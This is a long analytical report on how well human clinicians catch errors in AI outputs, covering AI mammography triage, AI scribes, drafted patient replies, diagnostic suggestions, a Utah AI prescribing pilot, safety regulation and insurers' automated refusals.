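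The designers showed the risk score from the start because they expected radiologists to recall patients more readily from a high-risk list and less readily from a low-risk one. They were using the low-prevalence effect rather than trying to remove bias altogether. In the high-risk list, one examination in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis, which gives a radiologist good reason to stay alert.

Laboratory results are also a poor guide to clinical performance. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their test wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers. A test set with many cancers by itself changes how radiologists read. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading such a set without AI had markedly higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the original screening assessments. Results also depend on the tool and the test.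 The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate overall with AI support.

Laboratory studies could equally understate the problem. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, while a screening radiologist may see thousands. In MASAI, the gain in detection grew from 20% at the interim analysis to 29% at the end, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing trust in the AI may be part of the reason. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead to over-reliance later.

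### Clearing images without a radiologist

A more radical proposal is to let the AI clear low-risk examinations with no human reader. Based on the interim figures, automatically clearing examinations with scores of 1 to 7 would have removed about two-thirds of the readings that remained in the AI group and avoided 253 false alarms, but it would have missed six cancers that radiologists found.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives a similar estimate from a retrospective sample, in which 26 of 949 cancers found at screening (2.7%) had scores of 1 to 7, compared with 2.5% in MASAI. The Norwegian radiologists had not seen the scores, which were added retrospectively, so the match is mild evidence that seeing a low score did not make MASAI's radiologists miss many more of these cancers. The sample also allows a rough estimate of how many cancers would be missed by dropping the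 second reader but keeping the first. Among cancers with scores below 10, 21 had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists. One reader chosen at random would have missed about half of those, or 1% of all the cancers found at screening.

Studies disagree about how good AI is on its own. In Stockholm, Dembrower and colleagues found AI alone on par with two radiologists, as AuntMinnie reported in 2023. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, a simulation with Australian data, starts from the position that AI can't match programmes with several readers. It found gains from using AI as a second reader or to filter cases in which it was highly confident. Diabetic eye screening offers a precedent for using AI alone. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI, with no specialist checking its results, met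 the targets for US approval, with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

Radiologists in MASAI also recalled women for symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. Symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with AI scores of 1 to 9. A programme that clears images automatically would have to send women with symptoms to a person, whatever the AI's score.

It would also be hard to check. In a sample of the discarded examinations, radiologists would find roughly one cancer in every 5,000. By the rule of three, showing that the rate of missed cancers is below that level would take about 15,000 examinations with no cancer found, or 300 hours of reading at 50 an hour. Even then, the sample would not reveal cancers that radiologists also overlook. Many of those would later be diagnosed as interval cancers, but only after about two years.

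### Other products, populations and versions

MASAI tested one AI product with one make of mammography machine. All the reading took place at one hospital unit, where most of the radiologists were experienced and recall rates were low by international standards. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a different product, Google's system, on 115,973 past NHS mammograms in England. The AI had higher sensitivity than the first human reader (54.1% against 43.7%) and only slightly lower specificity. When the researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new data differed from the old. In a triage system, a badly set threshold would send the wrong number of women to a second reader.

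More evidence should come from England. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun for EDITH, a trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women. The programme will run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Software updates pose a similar problem within a single product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of an AI model with version 2.1. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1%. It was no better at picking out interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, and gave 44.5% of them a score of 10, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

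The MASAI team is keeping its mammograms so that researchers can run later versions of the AI on them. These tests will show how a new version scores the images, but not how radiologists respond to it. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced readers who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. The magazine recommends local audits after such updates.

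### Loss of skill

Radiologists who rely on AI might become worse at reading mammograms without it. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. A standard measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can become cancer. AI can raise this rate while it is in use, and in one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%.

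A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, across 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was not randomised, so the cause is uncertain. For example, once a centre has AI, the patients doctors examine without it may differ from those they examined before. Even if the decline is real, doctors could be making less effort on days without AI, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Sánchez, whose search ran to August 2026, found no other study that tested the effect directly.

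MASAI offers a rough check on whether radiologists who use AI become worse at reading mammograms without it. The same radiologists read for both groups, so any loss of unaided skill would have lowered detection in the control group and made the AI look better than it was. The control group's detection rate was 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, close to the programme's rate of about 5 before the trial. This suggests that experienced radiologists who kept reading regularly without AI lost little skill over 20 months. It is much weaker evidence about radiologists who stop reading without AI, or about trainees who have never done so.

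## Drafting clinical notes, patient messages, diagnoses and prescriptions

A doctor checking an AI-drafted note against the conversation it records often has little but memory to go on, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's score can look at the mammogram again. Clinicians also review AI-drafted replies to patients and AI suggestions about diagnosis, and in Utah physicians now review prescriptions written by an AI. Researchers have measured fairly well how often such outputs are wrong. They know much less about how many of the errors clinicians catch, and most of the evidence on that comes from simulations.

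### Notes drafted from recorded consultations

An AI scribe transcribes the consultation, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note for the clinician to edit and sign. The tools save time. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites an evaluation of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health centres. Those who adopted a scribe spent 13 fewer minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled time, and trainee doctors spent 94 fewer. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises a randomised trial in which documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day with no loss of note quality.

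At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of these drafts and invented content (hallucinations) in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe misreported something that was said, for example by attributing it to the wrong person. The physicians rated most errors as mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft wrongly said that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had an error this serious.

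These are only the errors that physicians noticed when asked to look, so the true error rate is probably higher. The audit can't show how many serious errors would have got through on an ordinary day, and neither can the data on editing. Physicians left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) unchanged, but a careful reader could have left many more alone, since physicians found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of the drafts in the audit. The differences between physicians are more worrying. On average, one changed 1.9% of the AI's words and another changed 69.3%. Specialty and taste in prose must explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

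### Why omissions are harder to catch

A doctor who reads an invented sentence may remember that nobody said it. An omission is harder to notice because the note still reads well. To find it, the doctor has to recall the consultation independently and compare it with the note, which, as *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out, brings back part of the work the AI scribe was supposed to remove. The paper also distinguishes content that the model dropped from content that was never in the recording. If a doctor examines a patient's abdomen in silence and finds nothing unusual, improving the language model will not get that finding into the note.

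*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the best recent audit of commercial products, tested three AI scribes on the same 142 consultations in June and August 2026. Some were UK consultations with real clinicians and actors as patients, some were US encounters, and the researchers wrote the rest. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and then two models from different companies tried to refute each reported error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of notes. The figure drops to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded, since a scribe connected to the patient's record might not have had to supply them. Two clinicians checked samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33.

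Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the three products also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still described the rash under "physical examination". Wrong drug names, doses or instructions also made up 18.5% of the safety-related feedback from users in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025). *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch cardiology clinic whose scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch for "plant care". Any reader would catch that mistake, but someone who doesn't remember the right dose could easily miss a plausible wrong one.

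The "one note in three" figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction with a lenient one, keeping the reviewing model and the evidence the same, the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of notes failed, depending on the standard. The strict standard also rejected real errors, since a physician judged all nine rejected candidates in one sample to be real. Differences in standards may explain why omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits but only 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' audit. The fraction of notes with omissions varied much less, at 15.4% in their audit and 18% at Davis.

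The unit used to count errors matters just as much. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They judged 1.47% of the sentences to be hallucinated, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was 3.45% of transcript sentences. If hallucinations fell at random, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one. A supplier could truthfully advertise either the per-sentence or the per-note rate. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower the per-note rate somewhat.

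A second AI could check the first one's notes, but it would help least with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-generated hospital summaries. Their companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), found that AI checkers do little better than chance at noticing what a note leaves out. If a clinic uses both an AI scribe and an AI checker, doctors should therefore spend most of their review time looking for omissions.

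None of this shows how often doctors catch errors in the notes they sign, and the randomised trials don't either. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomised 238 physicians to one of two scribes or a control group. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the physicians reported that notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, mostly omissions or wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event. The error data came from surveys, not from an audit of notes. One reported event is reassuring only if clinicians notice and report most of the harm, and an allergy left out of a note may do no harm until another doctor prescribes the drug a year later.

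Raka and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that relying on review assumes that the reviewer is competent and that the review actually happens, and that the published evidence addresses neither assumption. By then, AI scribes had documented more than 2.5 million encounters in a single year at one US health system. The rate at which reviewers catch errors in notes is an assurance gap, but it would not be especially hard to fill. The researchers suggest planting errors in notes from simulated consultations and counting how many of them trainees find.

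### Replies to patients' messages

Many patients can now message their doctor through an online portal, and the volume has grown enough that hospitals want help replying. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement at a Dutch hospital. GPT-4 receives the patient's message with selected details from the chart, such as allergies and medication, and drafts a reply. The clinician sees both the message and the draft, and chooses whether to start from the draft or a blank page. The software does not let anyone send the draft straight to the patient.

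Clinicians mostly don't use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the electronic logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 and found they used the drafts 19.4% of the time. Better prompts raised the figure from 12% to 20%. The Dutch clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but only a quarter of the 919 kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording. In one of the 23 studies covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

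These rejection rates do not measure how many errors clinicians catch, so they are not proof of careful review. Clinicians discard drafts for being too long, sounding too sweet or recommending appointments too readily. A doctor could reject four drafts for their style and then send a fifth that contains wrong advice.

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors on average and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts without any edits. The study was small and no real patients were at stake, but it directly tested whether physicians catch errors in AI drafts, and a catch rate of about one in three is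 low.

How much that matters depends on how serious the errors are. In another study from the review, radiation oncologists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models may do better. The same study found that physicians' replies were more alike when they worked from AI drafts. Anchoring could explain this, but the drafts may also have reminded physicians of things worth saying. A live study by Tai-Seale and colleagues is somewhat reassuring because it includes examples of physicians keeping the AI's pleasantries and rewriting the medical content.

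The drafts don't reliably save time. In the Dutch hospital, replies that made real use of the draft took a median of 153 seconds, against 157 for those written from scratch. Writing was 14 seconds faster, but clinicians took 19 seconds longer to begin, presumably because they had to read the draft. The New York system reduced turnaround time by 6.76%, but it drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of AI drafting. Clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, though many felt less burdened.

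*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies, sentence by sentence, to estimate how much a clinician would have to add and delete. On one set of 300 messages, drafts from three small open models without any special adaptation contained on average 26% of what the clinician wrote, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything in the clinician's reply. The models were particularly poor at writing questions for the patient. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft said the drug might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

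Failing to ask a necessary question is also an omission. It can matter more than any false statement, because the draft may be fluent, polite and medically reasonable but address the wrong problem. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* likewise judged information gathering to be a weakness in 52 of 139 AI replies to general messages.

Two numbers in the Dartmouth announcement are easy to misread. It describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, but about 144,000 of these were training data, and the three evaluation sets contained 700 messages in total. It also says that adapting the models improved accuracy by 33%, but this is a relative gain on a very low score. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.14 on one test set and from 0.16 to 0.20 on another. A perfect match is not a realistic target, since two good doctors would write different replies to the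 same patient. The researchers have not yet measured how long clinicians spend editing.

### Suggested diagnoses

When an AI suggests diagnoses, the clinician sees a short list of possible conditions with reasons for each and combines it with what they already know. The clinician then signs their own diagnosis, so the AI's suggestions may never appear in the record.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic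 reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. They also put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors lowered accuracy only in the cases where they appeared, and all the cases were equally hard, the physicians would have put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with bad advice. That figure probably overstates how well they catch AI errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest had no bad advice to resist.

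The trial shows that physicians can be misled by wrong advice even after training. Because every participant had both training and access to AI, it can't show how much the training helped or whether AI made anyone worse than they would have been alone. The cases were fictitious and the advice was wrong half the time, far more often than a useful product would be. This might have made the physicians suspicious, in which case they would miss more errors in practice. On the other hand, a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test. Sánchez notes that fluent, confident text may worsen automation bias, but found no study that tests this directly. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge against over-reliance.

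A simulation with Spanish family doctors comes closer to a real consultation and has the comparison group that the Pakistani trial lacks. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 doctors held 260 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients with deliberately difficult conditions. In 140 consultations, the doctor saw suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-4o. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background without showing the doctor anything. After statistical adjustment, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the suggestions and 62.3% without them.

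Because the assistant also ran when its suggestions were hidden, we can compare how often doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it in both conditions:

| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| AI was wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

When the AI was wrong, doctors who could not see its answer still made the same mistake 40% of the time. This is the problem of shared difficulty described earlier, and no warning about automation bias would fix it. Seeing the AI's answer raised doctors' agreement with it by about 17 percentage points when it was wrong and about 18 when it was right. The doctors benefited overall because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

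The numbers are small, and the increase in agreement with wrong suggestions was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The comparison also favours the AI in one respect, because doctors without it could not look anything up. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, as an affiliation. Doctors with the assistant did no better than the assistant alone, and on the easiest quarter of cases it lowered their accuracy by about 8 points. The last result is exploratory, but it fits the idea that advice does little to help people who would already get a case right and can lead them to a wrong answer.

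Evidence from clinics suggests that AI support can reduce errors. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without, according to physicians who rated a sample of the records. The study found no significant difference in patients' reported outcomes. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped run the study.

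The Kenyan tool reversed the usual roles by having the clinician work first while the AI checked the record in the background and raised an alert when it detected a possible problem. Clinicians who have already formed a view are less likely to anchor on the AI's suggestion, and the AI's checking does not deteriorate over a long run of uneventful cases. The clinician can still dismiss a correct alert or act on a false one, but if the AI misses an error, the patient is usually no worse off than without the tool. This arrangement is therefore easier to defend in a safety case than one in which the clinician is the last check on the AI.

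### Prescriptions in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026 goes further than any of these uses because it removes the physician, in stages, from most decisions. "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI may issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, but in a renewal, someone has previously decided that the patient should have the drug.

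The rule of three gives these 95% limits on the error rate:

| Stage | What the physician does | Limit if no errors turn up |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews each decision afterwards | About 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

When physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, a clean record on 100 patients is therefore still consistent with three wrong prescriptions in every 100. After that, review can still correct a prescription, but the patient may already be using it. One error among the 500 would raise the limit from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

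A physician who sees the AI's choice first may just agree with it, in which case a clean record shows only that the two agreed. If physicians would notice 60% of the AI's errors, the upper limits on its error rate become about 5% after 100 patients and 1% after 500. A second physician could test whether the first is just agreeing by choosing a treatment for some patients without seeing the AI's answer.

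For mild acne and a short list of creams, an error rate below 1% may be acceptable, and human doctors also make mistakes. The list of permitted drugs probably does more for safety than the reviews do, because it limits the harm a wrong choice can cause. The safety case is weakest for rare dangers. If the AI always mishandled a circumstance affecting one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that no such patient appeared among the first 500.

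Weekly sampling has to catch any errors the first two stages missed and any new faults. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 0.6% of all prescriptions are wrong, each week's sample would have only an 11% chance of containing an error, and the first would take about nine weeks to appear on average. If Utah or another state extended the same schedule to drugs that can do serious harm, 500 clean reviews would be far too few.

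### Whether regulators require a measured catch rate

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log, a safety case report and a named clinician who takes responsibility for safety. For each hazard, the organisation estimates how severe and how likely the harm is, records how it will control the risk, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

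For an AI scribe, the hazard log might list a draft that omits an allergy, with the clinician's review as the control. The organisation would then rate the hazard as less likely because of the review, which assumes a catch rate even if nobody writes it down. A review that catches 90% of missing allergies cuts the risk to a tenth, but one that catches a third leaves two-thirds of it. The standards do not require anyone to measure the catch rate, and they set no minimum. A demanding safety officer could insist on a test with seeded errors, and the standards provide a natural place to record the result.

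US law uses clinician review as one test of whether software is regulated. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. To qualify, the software must make recommendations to a health professional and must not analyse medical images, which excludes the mammography tools described earlier. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

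The FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends that suppliers explain the software's logic, the data behind it and how they validated it. The guidance takes some account of working conditions, since under it software for urgent decisions fails the test because the clinician has no time for an independent review. The revision is more permissive about software that offers only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

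The US test concerns what the software lets clinicians do, so a supplier can pass it without showing that any clinician has caught an error. The 44 physicians in Pakistan could consult other sources, had training in evaluating AI output and had more than 12 minutes per case, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Explanations may not help much either, because a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one. A hospital that buys exempt software therefore can't assume that the FDA has checked how well its doctors will review the output, and would have to measure that itself.

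## Refusing health insurance cover with a doctor's sign-off

Many US states require a doctor to review a case before a health insurer refuses to pay for care on medical grounds. The doctor works for the insurer and usually never meets the patient. Software now does much of the work before the doctor signs, and former employees of one large insurer say its doctors signed refusals without opening the patient's file.

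### How insurers reach a refusal

Insurers can review care before treatment (prior authorisation), during a stay in a facility, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. The reviewer usually decides whether the care is "medically necessary" under the plan's rules. Former executives told ProPublica that, in the traditional process for bills, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, makes the decision. Regulators said they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their own expertise.

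Software can compare billing codes with a list, predict how long a patient will need care, or check the submitted documents against the coverage criteria. Approvals often don't need a doctor, so sign-off protects only against wrong refusals. Requiring a doctor here is reasonable, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without treatment, whereas a wrong approval mostly costs money. But sign-off helps only if the doctor can tell when a refusal is wrong.

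### Cigna's batch refusals

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna had built it more than a decade earlier as a simple matching rule, not AI in the modern sense. Staff listed the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. If a claim was for something not listed for the patient's diagnosis, the system marked it for refusal, and a medical director signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

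Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, the work would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to occupy roughly 150 doctors full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the system's development, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Before PXDX, Cigna had paid many small claims because reviewing them cost more than the bill.

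Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. Muney defended the list as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, but he agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

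If the former employees are right, the catch rate must have been close to zero, and the refusals were only as accurate as the list. The documents don't show how accurate the list was, but one case shows how it could fail. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

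ProPublica reported that a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members sued in California the same year, alleging that the company failed to conduct the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Neither the inquiry nor the lawsuit is a finding that Cigna's use of PXDX was illegal.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

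The dispute over nH Predict concerns a predictive tool and a review process that involves more people. Medicare is the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and private insurers run a version called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after hospital for Medicare Advantage members, many of whom go to a skilled nursing facility to recover. nH Predict uses past patients' experience to estimate how long a member will stay there, how much function they will regain and what help they will need afterwards. The plaintiffs describe the tool as AI, while UnitedHealth calls it a "data-driven care support tool".

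The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgment to cut off cover. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies this. It says about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but not refuse it. According to the memorandum, they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

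However, the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay is still necessary. By this account, the tool influences when a patient's cover comes up for possible refusal, even if the doctor never sees the prediction. A coordinator who expects a patient to leave after 14 days might also be quicker to refer the case on day 15. The prediction would then have anchored the coordinator's judgment before the case reached the doctor. A careful medical director could still correct for this, and the most useful evidence would be how often medical directors approve the cases referred to them.

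No court has decided whether the allegation is true. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how it designed and oversaw nH Predict and how it evaluated and paid the staff who make recommendations. The company does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code, so a trial may reveal more about how people used the predictions than about how accurate they were.

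The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That finding doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, and it can't separate the tool's effect from that of naviHealth's staff, who arrived at the same time. The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to seek class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

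### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation before 2026. In January 2026, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot introduced it in six states for services such as steroid injections for back pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigned a private technology company to each state and encouraged the companies to use AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for records of the pilot, reports that little is known about the companies' systems. One company, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready.

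CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The doctor asks for approval in advance, or treats the patient and lets the company review the claim before Medicare pays.
2. The company uses its technology and clinicians to check the request against Medicare's coverage criteria, normally within three days.
3. If the company intends to refuse, a clinician must first conduct a medical review and confirm that the request doesn't meet the criteria. The company may also refuse because of technical errors or missing documents.
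4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition.
5. To appeal formally, the doctor has to provide the service anyway, submit the claim and have Medicare deny it.

The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that they lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But an appeal requires someone to go ahead with treatment after Medicare has indicated it won't cover it, so many wrong refusals will probably never be appealed. CMS says it also scores the companies on accuracy and speed, and can withhold payment or remove them from the pilot. According to the records EFF obtained, low scores cut a company's pay by only 5–10%. A company could make up for a 10% cut by refusing about 11% more requests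 of the same value, if those refusals weren't overturned.

Most of the established failures so far are administrative. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. It told the Arizona contractor that no decision letters had gone out. Both companies described start-up problems, and the Arizona contractor said its problems were technical and did not affect its clinical reviews. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state. EFF's records show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests. Doctors have reported patients waiting in pain. None of these records shows how many refusals were medically wrong or how long clinicians spent on each.

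The pilot has reduced treatment. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers can't yet say whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary.

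WISeR was still running in early December 2026. In July, the Senate defeated an attempt to repeal it in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had voted to cut off its funding, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that left the pilot running expires on December 11.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

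Critics of insurers often cite the share of appeals that patients win. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), cites government reports in which 75% of refused Medicare Advantage requests, and 95% of those for care after a hospital stay, "were overturned on appeal". These percentages can only describe refusals that someone appealed, so they don't show that most refusals were wrong.

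Take an invented example with round numbers. An insurer issues 10,000 refusals, patients appeal 100 of them, and they win 80. Assume for now that every appeal reaches the right answer. The number of wrong refusals still depends almost entirely on the 9,900 that nobody appealed:

| Wrong refusals among the 9,900 (invented) | Wrong refusals in total | Share of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0.8% |
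| 5% | 575 | 5.75% |
| 80%, the same as among appeals | 8,000 | 80% |
| All | 9,980 | 99.8% |

The 80% success rate probably overstates the error rate among all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a large bill or a determined doctor. But the low number of appeals does not mean the other refusals were right. PXDX mostly covered tests costing a few hundred dollars, and former Cigna executives said the company knew many patients would pay rather than appeal. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of these refusals. Rogin, reporting for PBS in 2023, cited federal data in which customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million refusals.

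Multiplying the share of refusals appealed by the share of appeals won gives a minimum for the share of refusals that would be overturned if all were appealed. In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, members appealed about one in five prior authorisation refusals and won about 80% of those appeals, according to the committee that investigated the company. The minimum for those plans is therefore about 16%. At PXDX's expected appeal rate, the minimum could not exceed 5%, even if patients won every appeal.

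Appeals can also give the wrong answer. Van Terheyden lost his first appeal and won his second on the same blood test. Other appeals succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse on the original file.

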